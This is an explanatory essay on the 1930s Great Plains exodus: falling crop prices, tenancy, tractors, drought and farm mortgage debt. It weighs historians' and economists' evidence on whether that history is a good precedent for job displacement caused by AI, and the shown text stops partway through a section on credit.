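# The 1930s Great Plains exodus as a precedent for AI job displacement and its policy responses

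## What happened on the Great Plains, and why is it compared with AI?

The Great Plains are the dry grassland farming region of the United States that runs from Texas north to the Dakotas and Montana. In the 1920s and 1930s, farmers there faced falling crop prices, heavy mortgages and machines that reduced the need for workers. A drought that began in 1931 turned the topsoil to dust in places. Many people left. President Franklin D. Roosevelt responded with the New Deal, a programme of economic relief and reform that included payments to farmers, jobs for the unemployed and help with debts. "Dust Bowl" became the name for both the soil erosion and the area it hit hardest. Commentators on artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a precedent because they think AI may displace office workers as tractors displaced farmers.

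### From the wheat boom to the war boom

Settlers ploughed the southern Plains slowly at first. *Scaling the Dust Bowl*, by the historian Geoff Cunfer, maps cropland by county and shows that by 1900 farmers had ploughed more than a fifth of the land in fewer than three dozen counties. Ploughing expanded greatly in the following decades. Wheat prices rose to a peak during the First World War, and farmers, some with tractors, ploughed new land to grow more wheat while prices were high.

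Prices dropped after the war. Cotton sold for 35 cents a pound in 1919 (Bays 2004, *Oakies*, in the *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains*) and 19 cents by 1928 (Long and Siu 2018, *Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land*), so more than half of the eventual fall came before the Depression began. Farmers mostly responded by growing more. A family with a fixed loan payment needed more bales to meet it when each bale brought less, but when every family did the same, the surplus grew and the price fell again. The Oklahoma Historical Society's *Tenant Farming in Oklahoma* describes this spiral among the state's cotton growers. Most Oklahomans had already been through nearly a decade of hard times by the crash of October 1929, according to Oklahoma Humanities.

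In the wheat country the same years looked like a boom. The rains were good, and mechanisation (tractors, combines and trucks replacing human and animal power) raised output. The population of the 20 counties that the dust would later hit worst grew by about a quarter between 1920 and 1930. Farmers paid for much of this expansion with borrowed money. According to Bays, they kept ploughing in the hope that one good year would clear their debts on land and equipment.

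Wheat fell from $1.18 a bushel in 1928 to 38 cents in 1932, and cotton fell to 6 cents a pound. The banking crisis cut off credit at the same time, and lenders turned to foreclosure, legally seizing and selling mortgaged property after borrowers stopped paying. A drought followed, which Long and Siu date from the winter of 1931 and call the worst in more than a century of weather records.

In 1933, Roosevelt's first year in office, the new Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) began paying farmers to plant less so that prices would rise. The dust storms continued. The National Weather Service's *88th Anniversary of "Black Sunday"* uses weather logs to reconstruct the most famous one. On 14 April 1935, a black cloud moving at 50 to 60 miles an hour reached Dodge City, Kansas, at 2:49 p.m. and immediately brought almost total darkness. By the next morning, the storm had covered an area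 about 800 miles long and 300 to 500 miles wide. Smithsonian Magazine's *This 1000-Mile Long Storm Showed the Horror of Life* traces the name "Dust Bowl" to the day of the storm, when Associated Press reporter Robert Geiger was in the worst-hit part of the Plains. The federal government created the Soil Conservation Service less than two weeks later, according to the Oklahoma Mesonet.

Bays dates real relief for the migrants who had reached California to 1940, when heavy federal defence spending on the West Coast let many of them leave the orchards for shipyards and bomb plants.

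### Three areas under one name

Popular accounts run together three areas that had different crops and different troubles.

The smallest is a block of 20 counties around the Oklahoma and Texas panhandles, reaching into Colorado and Kansas. By 1936 the Soil Conservation Service had identified these 16 million acres as the worst wind-eroded land in the country. Only 120,859 people lived there in 1930, about one American in a thousand.

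This block was part of the wider Plains, which Long and Siu count as ten states from Montana to Texas. Drought and erosion affected much of the region, but unevenly, and men outside the 20 counties were less likely to move away than men inside them.

Most "Okies" came from outside the Dust Bowl. Californians used the name for poor white newcomers from Oklahoma, Texas, Arkansas and Missouri, and much of that area grew cotton and lay outside the dust. In *The Dust Bowl Migration*, the historian James Gregory (2004) estimates that 300,000 to 400,000 people from these four states settled in California during the 1930s. Most left eastern Oklahoma and Texas and nearby parts of Arkansas and Missouri, which had "drought and depression but little dust". Even if every resident of the panhandle counties had moved to California, they would have made up less than half of the total.

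Gregory traces the mislabelling to the summer of 1935, when the economist Paul Taylor noticed white families with Oklahoma, Texas and Arkansas number plates looking for harvest work in California's San Joaquin Valley. Taylor wrote a magazine article that called them refugees from dust, drought and depression, and later journalists shortened this to "Dust Bowl refugees".

Bays treats the episode as two catastrophes that happened side by side, one among cotton tenants and the other among wheat farmers in the dust. That account leaves out people from towns and cities, who Gregory finds made up at least half of the migrants to California. The Oklahoma Historical Society attributes the "vast majority" of departures from its state to the eviction of farm tenants, but it offers no count to support this, and Gregory's estimate casts doubt on it.

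### Owners, tenants, sharecroppers and hired hands

How a bad year or a new machine affected a farm family depended on the family's claim to the land. In 1935, 131,000 of Oklahoma's 213,000 farmers were tenants, and fewer than three in ten owned all the land they worked, according to *Legal Aspects of Landlord-Tenant Relationships in Oklahoma* (Coleman and Hockley, 1940).

An owner with a mortgage could lose the farm to the lender. A tenant rented and managed the farm, supplied his own equipment and work animals, and paid the landlord in cash or a share of the crop. A sharecropper supplied little besides labour and usually received half the crop. The landlord provided the animals and most other inputs, and directed the daily work. In several leading cases, Oklahoma's supreme court described the sharecropper as a hired hand who takes his wages in crops, with no more legal possession of the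 farm than a labourer has of a factory. Wage hands, who worked for cash, ranked below sharecroppers.

The categories of farm tenancy overlapped in practice and varied by region. Eastern Oklahoma grew cotton as the Deep South did, but most of its tenants were share tenants, not sharecroppers, according to *Where the great plains and south collide*, a history of farm tenancy in the state.

Tenants had very little security. The usual lease in Oklahoma was a one-year oral agreement that ended without notice from either side. A landlord who bought a tractor or decided to plant less could therefore clear the land without a foreclosure by waiting for the end of the year. At the start of 1935, more than half of the state's tenants had been on their farms for less than two years. A lack of credit could also ruin a tenant who had no mortgage. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Sharecropping and Tenant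 Farming* describes growers who faced five-cent cotton and insolvent banks and could not borrow the money to plant a crop.

Writers who compare these people with office workers seldom say which group they mean. A salaried accountant is more like a sharecropper than a wheat farmer with a mortgage, because the accountant has no farm to lose to a lender and keeps the job only as long as the employer wants the work done.

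### The assumed chain, and where historians dispute it

The comparison with AI rests on an account in which the tractor set off a single chain of causes, though historians dispute several of the links. In this account, machines let fewer people grow more, and the surplus pushed prices down. Lower prices left farmers unable to pay their debts. Families who lost their farms left the region, and the government eventually provided relief.

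Historians disagree about what caused the dust storms. In *Dust Bowl*, which many American history courses assign, Donald Worster blames commercial farmers who mechanised, ploughed up the grass that held the soil and ignored the limits of the land. Worster studied two counties, while Cunfer studied 208 and found weaker links between ploughing and dust. Farmers in Harding County, New Mexico, had ploughed only 9 percent of the land, yet severe storms struck it repeatedly. Of the 60 counties in the dust region of 1935–36, 42 still had more than half of their native grass. From year to year, the storms followed changes in drought more closely than changes in ploughing, and Kansas newspapers reported ferocious dust storms as early as the 1880s, when most of the sod was intact. Cunfer still thinks farming was probably the deciding factor in the Texas Panhandle, where the drought was milder and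 the ploughing recent. But if weather did most of the damage, then part of the ruin on the Plains had little to do with machines, and nothing in the spread of AI corresponds to a drought.

The exodus is also in doubt. Long and Siu followed individual men from one census to the next and found that in the 20 worst-hit counties, farmers were the occupational group least likely to move. They also found that people left at a rate only somewhat higher than in the 1920s. The counties lost population mainly because newcomers stopped arriving.

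Government aid may have come at the wrong stage, before families were displaced rather than after. The AAA paid landowners to take land out of production, and Bays describes how many of them then mechanised, merged their holdings, ended leases and evicted sharecroppers. For those families, the programme came before the tractor and helped to pay for it. They were displaced in the plain sense of losing a job or a farm because fewer people now did the work, and public money was one of the causes.

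### From Steinbeck's tractors to AI

The popular image of a machine putting families off their land owes most to John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). Its Joad family sets out from Sallisaw, which TravelOK's *Dust Bowl Days* notes is in eastern Oklahoma, far from the panhandle. In the novel, one tractor driver replaces a dozen or more tenant families and ploughs through their yards. A tenant looking for someone to blame learns that the driver answers to a bank, and the bank to somebody in the East. Steinbeck knew the migrant camps because he had written newspaper articles about them in 1936. The novel is good evidence of how Americans at the time pictured machines and banks, but not of how many tenants tractors displaced.

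The image is applied to AI mostly by commentators and seldom by researchers. In 2022 an article from Centro Machiavelli, an Italian think tank, compared workers who have lost ground to offshoring, robots and algorithms with Steinbeck's frightened farmers facing unreachable banks. It argues that Roosevelt intervened on behalf of the poor, while recent presidents have done little or nothing. It does not discuss the AAA evictions.

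In the undated *The impending Digital Dust Bowl*, the analyst firm TBR coined a phrase for the comparison, predicting a "Digital Dust Bowl of displaced manufacturing, clerical and middle-management workers". The firm argues that cheap analytics and machine-learning software is destabilising the labour market much as automated farm machinery destabilised the topsoil. The analogy is loose because it compares today's workers to the soil rather than to the farmers, and it depends on a link between machines and dust that Cunfer's maps weaken.

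Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, makes a more serious case. In an interview with Catherina Gioino (2026), *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives*, he called the Great Depression "partly a success of agriculture". Productivity rose enormously and the country needed fewer farmers, but "we had no ability to move people out of the rural sector" until the government did so through the Second World War. Stiglitz expects AI to hit routine white-collar jobs hardest and sees no institutions ready to manage the move. Gioino's companion piece, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (2026), adds the policy conclusion that government must help people move from where nobody needs them to where they might be more productive. Stiglitz has made this argument before. The economist Arnold Kling quotes an earlier article that calls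 farming "a victim of its own success", and notes a report that Stiglitz attributes the Depression to technological change, whereas most accounts attribute it to financial policy.

Stiglitz describes farmers who suffered because they could not leave the land, which is nearly the reverse of Steinbeck's story of the Joads, who are forced off it. The two accounts imply different remedies, so anyone who uses the 1930s as a guide to AI has to choose between them. The Joads needed protection against eviction, while a farmer stuck on the land needed a job elsewhere and a way to reach it.

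Other writers cite farm machinery as a precedent for AI without discussing the Plains or the Dust Bowl. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) lists the tractor, along with the disappearance of telephone switchboard operators and village blacksmiths, among cases where technology did eliminate jobs. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* uses agricultural machinery as a historical example in a hopeful argument, but acknowledges that the transition can bring hardship. An April article in Quartz (2026) gives the figures that optimists usually cite. Farming employed about 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 2 percent in 2000, and "the economy did not collapse". That is true, but the people who moved into new work over that century include the farmers' children and grandchildren, so the figures don't show what happened to a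 tenant whose lease ran out in 1934.

Some writers on white-collar work also compare AI job displacement with the decline in factory employment. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* calls the fall in factory jobs from 19.6 million in June 1979 to 11.5 million in December 2009 the closest historical template available. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who studies knowledge workers, draws the same parallel in a June article in Quartz (2026). Factory workers were employees, as most office workers are, and drought played no part in their job losses. But no New Deal followed the factory closures, whereas economists have been able to measure how the New Deal's farm payments, relief jobs and debt laws affected the people they reached on the Plains.

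## Did machines drive people off the land?

Tractors reduced the number of people American farms needed, but most of the reduction came after 1940, when the dust storms were over. The popular account nevertheless treats the tractor as the original cause of the exodus. The number of people living on farms rose by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, in the worst years of the Depression, which undid a decade of movement to the cities, according to Boone and Wilse-Samson's *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*. The national total hides local differences, though. Roughly speaking, machines pushed people out of some counties while farms in neighboring ones filled up.

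### What a tractor replaced

A tractor ploughs a field faster than a team of horses. It also saves the work of looking after the horses, which need food and care even on days when they do no work, and of growing their feed. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), a study of the American tractor from 1910 to 1960, estimates that a mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year.

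At three acres a horse, farm horses and mules ate the output of roughly 22 percent of all the cropland Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920. As tractors, cars and trucks replaced them, the cropland needed for work animals on and off farms fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers began growing crops for sale on land that had grown oats and hay for their own animals. Olmstead and Rhode think this extra land "almost surely" pushed down crop and livestock prices between the wars. If they are right, tractors also hurt farmers who never owned one, because those farmers sold into the same market.

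### Why large farms bought first, and then grew

The 1940 census suggests that tractors suited large farms better than small ones. Few of the smallest farms had a tractor, and the proportion rose with the value of a farm's output, to more than 76 percent of farms producing $6,000 to $9,999. Some economists argued the opposite, reasoning that horses eat whether or not they work, so a small farm with little ploughing to do should have gained most from getting rid of them.

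Olmstead and Rhode explain the pattern mainly by the supply of labour. A family that could do all its own work paid no wages, so a machine saved it little cash. A farm too large for the family to work alone needed hired hands, who were scarce and unreliable, so a machine that got the ploughing done on time was worth much more. Larger operators could probably also borrow on better terms. Some small farmers could still benefit from tractors without buying one, because many tractor owners ploughed for their neighbours for a fee. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some paid work for neighbours.

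Buying a tractor also gave a farmer a reason to expand. An early federal survey in North and South Dakota found that 44 percent of buyers had added land, by an average of 139 acres. Because having a larger farm also encouraged farmers to buy tractors, a correlation between farm size and tractor ownership cannot show how strong each effect was. To separate the effects, Olmstead and Rhode used state figures for eight years between 1920 and 1959. They assumed that some factors, such as the price of fuel, affect farm size only through the decision to buy a tractor, and that others, such as the date when settlers arrived, affect that decision only through farm size. They found that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) by about 8 percent. A 10 percent rise in those odds increased cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent. Growing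 farm size still explains only a small part of the tractor's spread. Falling costs relative to wages explain more, and better machines probably explain most of the rest.

On the Great Plains in the 1920s, some of the 139 acres came from unbroken grassland, where nobody lost a farm as a result. When the land came from a rented farm next door, the landlord could remove the tenant simply by letting a one-year lease run out.

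### How many workers?

Olmstead and Rhode start from a federal estimate that in 1944 tractors saved farmers about 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care compared with 1917 to 1921. Together, that is 1.7 billion hours a year, about 8 percent of the labour that agriculture needed. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that equals 850,000 workers. Farm people usually worked fewer hours than that, so the true equivalent is probably higher.

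The labour saved by tractors is harder to calculate after 1944, because farmers were also buying combines, corn pickers and cotton pickers, most of which needed a tractor to pull or power them. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that, at the 1944 rate of hours per acre, the crops of 1959 would have taken 3.67 billion more hours of labour than farmers actually used. In their cautious estimate, tractors account for three-quarters of the labour saved before harvest and none of that saved at harvest. Including the reduced time spent caring for animals, they estimate that tractors saved another 1.74 billion hours a year.

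Over the two periods together, tractors had saved 3.44 billion hours of labour by 1960, equivalent to at least 1.72 million workers, or 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. If we more generously credit tractors with a quarter of the labour saved at harvest and all of the labour saved before harvest, the total would rise to about 2.2 million workers. Neither figure covers mechanisation as a whole, since cars and trucks saved a further 1.5 billion hours in 1944 alone.

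Machines could save hours of work without putting anyone out of a job. A farmer who finished ploughing a week early might take on more land, find part-time work in town or rest, all without anyone leaving. The 850,000 is best read as the number of full-time workers who would have been needed to replace the machines.

Steckel and White (2012) make a larger claim in *Engines of Growth*. They compare the American economy of 1954 with an imaginary one that still farmed with the horses and mules of 1910, and conclude that mechanisation was worth 8 percent of national output. They also write that it moved more than eight million workers from farms to other jobs. This is more than the net fall they report in the number of farm workers, from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, so it presumably includes farmers' children who took other work from the start. Those children matter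 a great deal to the history of economic growth, but they were not evicted from farms.

The timing of mechanization fits poorly with the idea that machines drove people off the land in the 1930s. Half of the savings in labor hours that Olmstead and Rhode attribute to the tractor came after 1944. The farm population barely changed between 1910 and 1935. *Changing Technology and Employment in Agriculture* (Hopkins 1941), a study for the federal government, puts it at 30.9 million in 1910, 29.6 million in 1930 and 30.4 million in 1935. By Steckel and White's count, American farms had lost more than 40 percent of their 1910 population by 1954, and nearly all of that loss came after 1935.

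### Wheat first, cotton later

Farmers at the time, especially wheat farmers, had no doubt that machines were changing their work. In 1932 the Department of Agriculture judged the Great Plains the region best suited to mechanisation, citing its low rainfall, loose soil and "comparatively large stretches of level land". Hopkins's study, which drew on about 1,500 publications and a survey of some 4,300 farms, found that mechanisation affected how much labour farms required more than any other single factor. In 1910 one farm family supplied food and fibre for itself and two other families, and by 1930 it supplied itself and three others.

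Tractors spread first on wheat farms because the early models were poorly suited to row crops. The Fordson, which Henry Ford's company began to sell in 1917, could plough a field and pull a grain harvester, but it sat too low to drive between rows of growing corn or cotton without crushing them. One engineer estimated in 1922 that such a tractor could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. A corn farmer who bought one would still need nearly all of his horses. The Farmall of 1925 solved this problem with high clearance and adjustable wheels, but tractors like it took years to replace the older type. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) traces the spread of tractors county by county in the Midwest, through the wheat country of Kansas and the Dakotas in the 1920s and the corn country of Iowa, Illinois and Nebraska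 in the 1930s.

Census figures that Olmstead and Rhode collected show how far behind the cotton states were.

| Percentage of farms with a tractor | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 |
| Dakotas, Nebraska, Kansas, Minnesota, Iowa, Missouri | 8.4 | 26.5 | 44.7 |
| Mountain states, including Montana, Colorado and New Mexico | 6.5 | 17.9 | 28.3 |
| Oklahoma, Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana | 1.8 | 5.7 | 14.9 |

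Another national series, which Boone and Wilse-Samson quote from work by Sorensen, Fishback and Kantor, puts the share of farms owning tractors higher, at 16.8 percent in 1930 and 32.4 percent in 1940. In both series, the share rose by at least 70 percent in a decade of depression. Much of that buying came late in the 1930s, after New Deal money had begun to reach farmers.

These dates don't fit the popular account well in either of the two regions it combines. In the wheat country, tractors arrived during the 1920s, when the 20 counties at the centre of the later Dust Bowl were gaining people. Machines there helped farmers break new ground and arrived with settlers instead of driving them out. In the cotton country, where most of the "Okies" who went to California came from, only about one farm in seven had a tractor by the end of the 1930s.

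That last figure understates the effect of tractors on tenants. If a landlord bought one tractor and merged five tenant farms into his own, the next census would count one farm with a tractor and leave out the five that had disappeared. But cotton landlords also had a reason to keep their tenants. No company sold a mechanical cotton picker in quantity until 1948, so a landlord who replaced his tenants with a tractor in spring might have nobody to pick the crop in autumn. Some evicted their tenants anyway. Still, the low tractor numbers make it hard to believe that tractors alone made several hundred thousand people move.

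### Flat counties and hilly counties

Finding that counties with many tractors lost people in the 1930s would not prove that tractors were the cause. Farmers might have bought machines because their workers had already left, or a boom in a nearby city might have both drawn people away and given farmers the money to buy tractors. To separate cause from effect, an economist would want a reason for owning tractors that was unrelated to the events of the 1930s.

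Boone and Wilse-Samson try to separate the effect of machines from that of the Depression by using the slope of the land, which the Depression did not change. Tractors work badly on hillsides, so flat counties had mechanised more by 1930. The study covers rural counties across the United States and compares each with others in the same state. It also follows 9.3 million men from the 1930 census to the 1940 census by matching names, ages and birthplaces. Census takers in 1940 asked where each person had lived in 1935, so the study can trace where each man lived in 1930, 1935 and 1940.

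Between 1930 and 1935, hilly counties gained farm population relative to flat ones. A county with an average slope 10 percentage points steeper had a farm population about 5 percent larger by 1935 than it would otherwise have had. Newcomers from towns went to the hilly counties, and farm residents of flat counties were more likely to move away. The effect on moving away was modest. Making a county flatter by one standard deviation raised a farm resident's chance of leaving it by about 1.9 percentage points.

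Their most striking result is that men from flat counties were no more likely than men from hilly ones to leave farming in these years. In the textbook account of economic growth, farm workers displaced by machines move to the city and produce something more valuable. Because paid work was scarce, the extra people who left flat counties instead went to other farms, often poorer ones with fewer machines, where a family could keep a garden and feed itself. Hilly counties saw larger increases in vegetables grown for home use and relied more on family labour, but they did not hire more farmhands.

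People were also moving to farms. Residents were more likely to do so if their town depended on making durable goods such as cars and machinery, where the cuts were deepest. Many of these people seem to have gone home. Among men who moved from a non-farm home to a farm, the share living in the state of their birth rose by 6.5 percentage points, while it fell in every other group. Of the men who did not live on a farm in 1930, 18.7 percent of Black men and 8.3 percent of white men moved to one. Two-thirds of the Black men in the North who did so went to the South.

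Boone and Wilse-Samson point to ownership to explain why people left flat land, even though it can grow vegetables as well as hilly land can. Counties with many tenant farms had the biggest drops in farm population, and farm residents who owned their homes were much less likely to leave the county than those who rented. An owner could stop selling wheat and live on potatoes for three years, but a tenant needed the landlord's agreement to do that.

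Flat counties had not always lost people in this way. In every decade from 1860 to 1930, they did at least as well as hilly ones. The pattern appears only in the 1930s and, for the farm population, only in the first half of the decade. Machines spread throughout the 1920s without producing it, because farmhands who were no longer needed could still find work in town.

This is the best evidence available, but it has limits. Slope reflects more than tractor use. Flat farms were also bigger, hired more labour and sold more of what they grew, so the collapse of crop prices may have hurt them more even without tractors. The result holds after adjusting for drought, erosion and the mix of crops, but the paper states that it measures a whole style of farming rather than the effect of one more machine. The linked sample leaves out women and covers only 15 percent of the men in the 1930 census. The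 result is also a national average, which does not show what happened on the Plains in particular.

The timing also suggests that families did not simply leave when a tractor arrived. The number of tractors in the country levelled off at about one million in 1929 and did not rise sharply again until late in the 1930s. The flat counties lost people while farmers were buying few new machines, and this pattern had faded by the time they started buying again. Farms had already learned to manage with fewer people, and the economic slump in 1930 then caused people to leave. Boone and Wilse-Samson see a parallel in research by Jaimovich and Siu, which found that the long decline in routine jobs in recent American history happened entirely during recessions. In this pattern, the job losses that a machine makes possible can come years after it is introduced.

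### The farm as a trap

Stiglitz's remark that the Depression was partly the result of agriculture's success rests on a formal model. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) models what happens to an economy made up of farming and manufacturing when farming becomes more productive.

Farmers grow more, but people eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper, so prices fall further than output rises and farmers as a group earn less. If farm workers can move freely, enough of them leave for the city to restore the incomes of those who stay. This version of the model is set up so that everybody ends up better off. In a second version, moving is expensive, and falling farm incomes leave people unable to pay for the move that would raise their incomes. They stay and keep producing, which keeps food prices low. They also buy fewer manufactured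 goods, so factories earn less and, if city wages do not fall, dismiss workers, which leaves fewer jobs for anyone who does reach the city. In this way, a technical improvement in one industry can make a whole country poorer for years.

The paper supports this with figures on gross farm income, which fell from $17.9 billion in 1919 to $13.9 billion in 1929 and $6.4 billion in 1932. The loss after 1929 equalled 13 percent of the country's output in 1932. About three in ten Americans had lived on farms in 1920. Farm prices began falling steeply in August 1929, two months before the stock market crashed. Canada had no significant banking crisis but appears to have suffered about as badly as the United States, which the paper takes as a sign that banks were not the root cause.

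In their account, war production ended the trap because government spending created demand for everything factories could make, and the war effort moved people off farms to where the work was. It also left households with savings that they spent after 1945. According to Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, mobilisation for the armed forces and the defence industries turned the cotton states from a region with too many workers into one with too few. Farms that had lost few people during twenty years of falling prices abruptly lost millions.

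The model explains persuasively why farm people were stuck, but its explanation of the Depression has a gap, acknowledged in a footnote. Farm output in 1931 and 1932 was only slightly higher than in 1929, yet the prices farmers received fell by 56 percent. Productivity had been rising for decades and did not leap in 1929, so it cannot account for a collapse in three years. The paper's suggested explanation is that farmers and traders had been holding back stocks in the hope of better prices and finally gave up. That may be part of the answer, but a general fall in demand, with its causes in money and banking, explains the sudden drop more simply.

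The emphasis on moving costs is also doubtful. *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises*, a version of the same argument by Stiglitz, Greenwald and colleagues, puts them at the centre. But the share of Americans living on farms fell from 29.9 to 24.8 percent during the 1920s, when farm incomes were already poor, and in the early 1930s people were still moving in large numbers, though toward farms. Both facts suggest that the lack of factory jobs did more than the cost of moving to keep people on the land. Boone and Wilse-Samson regard their own results as consistent with the model, and the results do fit its account of farm workers failing to reach the cities. The two projects are not wholly independent, since Wilse-Samson worked as a research assistant on the earlier one. The distinction matters for policy because help with moving costs is of little use to a farmhand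 when city factories are laying people off.

### Pushed or pulled?

All of this assumes that farm workers left because farms stopped needing them. They may instead have left because they had found something better, and farmers may have bought machines to replace them. Either way, farms would have ended up with fewer workers and more machines, so those trends alone can't show which happened. Economists have debated this most thoroughly over a later case, the disappearance of hand-picked cotton after the Second World War.

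In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1986) used a statistical model of the market for cotton pickers to attribute 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to the pull of higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. They wrote that if machines had pushed people out, the manufacturers and the researchers who developed the machines shared responsibility for the social costs.

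People who were there gave conflicting accounts of whether machines drove families off the land. Planters in the Mississippi delta told investigators in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family on their land. A Mississippi tenant remembered more machines arriving each year, until they had taken over all but the ends of the rows, and then those too. In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought picking machines in 1950 in case they ran short of labour, but continued to have the crop picked by hand.

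Grove and Heinicke found that the real piece rate for picking cotton fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton. If better jobs had been drawing workers away, growers would have had to pay more to keep the ones who remained. Because pay and the number of pickers both fell, growers' demand for pickers must have fallen more than the supply of people willing to pick.

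Grove and Heinicke argue that earlier researchers were wrong to consider only factory wages and machines. The falling price of cotton also reduced the need for pickers, as did the federal government, which restricted how much cotton farmers could plant and in some years paid them to plant even less. In 1958 growers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton under one such programme, equal to 29 percent of the area planted two years before. Using better data for 12 states and a model that includes all four influences, Grove and Heinicke find that mechanisation and the government's acreage programmes did most to end hand picking. Factory wages did attract workers, though much less than Peterson and Kislev had thought.

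The argument that machines pushed workers out is stronger, because an explanation that relies on pull has to account for the fall in pay. But it cannot simply be applied to the 1930s, because both the machine and the economy were different. A cotton picker who lost his place in 1955 could look for work when factory jobs were plentiful. The historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull from the cotton fields and the 1950s as one of push.

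Hopkins's national figures allow only a rough version of the wage test for the 1930s. In the 1920s a hired farmhand earned about 1.8 times as much in a month as a factory worker earned in a week. By 1931–34 the ratio had fallen to 1.5, and by 1935–37 to 1.4. Farmers were evidently not bidding against factories for labour, and farmhands had more reason than before to prefer a factory wage. But the comparison assumes full-time work in both places, and a man leaving a farm in those years was unlikely to find a full-time factory job.

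## How did debt turn falling prices into lost farms?

Falling prices hurt every farmer who sold wheat or cotton, but only some lost their land. An owner without debts could spend less and wait for a better year, but one with a mortgage owed the same number of dollars whatever his crop was worth, and risked foreclosure if he fell behind. Debt accounts for a large share of the farms that changed hands between the wars. It explains less of the 1930s exodus, because much of the mortgage trouble on the Plains came ten years earlier, and Oklahoma and Texas had less of it than any neighboring state.

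### Borrowing at the top of the market

A farmer with a mortgage in 1919 usually paid only interest until the loan fell due, and then owed the whole principal at once. Few farmers expected to have that much cash, so they planned to repay the old loan with a new one, which lenders readily offered while land prices were rising. *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis* (Rajan and Ramcharan, 2012) describes buyers who put down 10 percent of the price, borrowed 50 percent from a bank and covered the rest with a second mortgage, sometimes from the seller. Bank mortgages made between 1917 and 1921 had short average terms, from 1.4 years in the South to 5 years in New England, according to *Commodity Price Shocks and Financial Stability* (Messer and Rieder, 2024).

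Someone who bought a $10,000 farm in this way had $1,000 of his own money in it. If land prices fell by 10 percent, the farm was worth exactly what he owed, and he would struggle to find anyone to renew both loans. Land prices in fact fell by more than 43 percent during the 1920s, judging by the Department of Agriculture's records of actual sales. (Farmers' own valuations in the census show a milder fall of 22 percent.)

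Most farm owners had no mortgage in 1920, and the average borrower could have survived a large fall in land prices. Jones and Durand (1954), in *Mortgage Lending Experience in Agriculture*, cite census figures showing that 41.1 percent of owner-operated farms were mortgaged that year, up from 33.6 percent in 1910, and that the average debt on those farms was 29.1 percent of their value. The owners in danger were those who had bought or expanded late in the boom, when loans were largest. The average new farm mortgage rose from $2,640 in 1917 to $3,460 in 1919.

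Total farm mortgage debt in the United States grew 236 percent between 1910 and 1923, from $3.2 billion to $10.8 billion. *Great Plains and Mountain States*, Jones and Durand's chapter on the region, gives increases of 223 percent in Kansas, 431 percent in South Dakota and 1,033 percent in Montana.

The Montana figure is less alarming than it looks, because settlers were still arriving and the state had very little debt to begin with. Montana's farmland grew by 159 percent between 1910 and 1920. Debt per acre, based on acreage in the nearest census, rose from about $1.25 to $5.50 in the state and from $3.65 to $11.30 nationally. Montana farmers owed less than half the national average per acre, but their land was much less reliable. From 1906 to 1916, four weather stations in the state recorded an average of about 16 inches of rain a year. Newcomers, mostly from wetter states to the east,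 took this for the normal climate and borrowed accordingly. The average fell to about 14 inches over the next eleven years and 11½ over the eleven after that.

### What the interest cost in wheat

At the average farm mortgage rate of about 6.1 percent, a loan of roughly $4,900 carried $300 a year in interest. The number of bushels of wheat a farmer had to sell to pay that interest is $300 divided by the price per bushel. The prices below are season averages from USDA's *Prices Received by Farmers, United States, 1908-55* (1956).

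| Wheat crop of | Price per bushel | Bushels to pay $300 interest | Bushels to repay $4,900 principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | $2.16 | 139 | 2,269 |
| 1921 | $1.03 | 291 | 4,757 |
| 1928 | $0.988 | 304 | 4,960 |
| 1932 | $0.375 | 800 | 13,067 |

The price of $1.18 often given for 1928 is the July price, at which the farmer needed 254 bushels to pay the interest. Prices had dropped below a dollar by August, and the crop as a whole sold for less than the July price. Four years later, the farmer needed between two and a half and just over three times as much wheat to pay the same interest, depending on which 1928 price is used.

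On land that yielded ten bushels an acre, paying the interest took the crop from 14 acres in 1919 and from 80 acres in 1932. Eighty acres was half the 160-acre plot that the original Homestead Act allowed each settler, and the farmer had to buy seed and fuel, pay taxes and feed a family from the rest. Some farmers got less than the national average price. *Grain Price Well Below Cost*, a Chicago dispatch that New Zealand's Evening Post printed in October 1932, put Kansas wheat at 20 cents a bushel, about a quarter of what it cost to grow. At that price, paying the interest took 1,500 bushels.

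The last column of the table shows why the short loans were so dangerous. A farmer could perhaps scrape together the interest in a bad year, but no ordinary wheat farm could produce an extra 13,000 bushels when the loan fell due. He depended on finding someone to lend to him again.

Farmers' costs also fell, but by less than the prices they received. In Jones and Durand's figures, the index of prices that farmers received dropped from 237 in May 1920 to 111 in June 1921, while the index of what they paid for goods, interest, taxes and wages fell from an average of 214 in 1920 to 155 in 1921. Farmers' net income fell from $9.3 billion in 1919 to an average of $5.7 billion from 1923 to 1929, and was $1.9 billion in 1932.

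### How easy credit made the fall worse

By 1922 farm incomes were back at their 1916 level, and they went on rising until 1929, though they never regained their 1919 level. Rajan and Ramcharan find this useful because the boom in farm incomes ended within a few years but the debts remained. If borrowing had done no harm of its own, the places that had borrowed most freely should have recovered like everywhere else.

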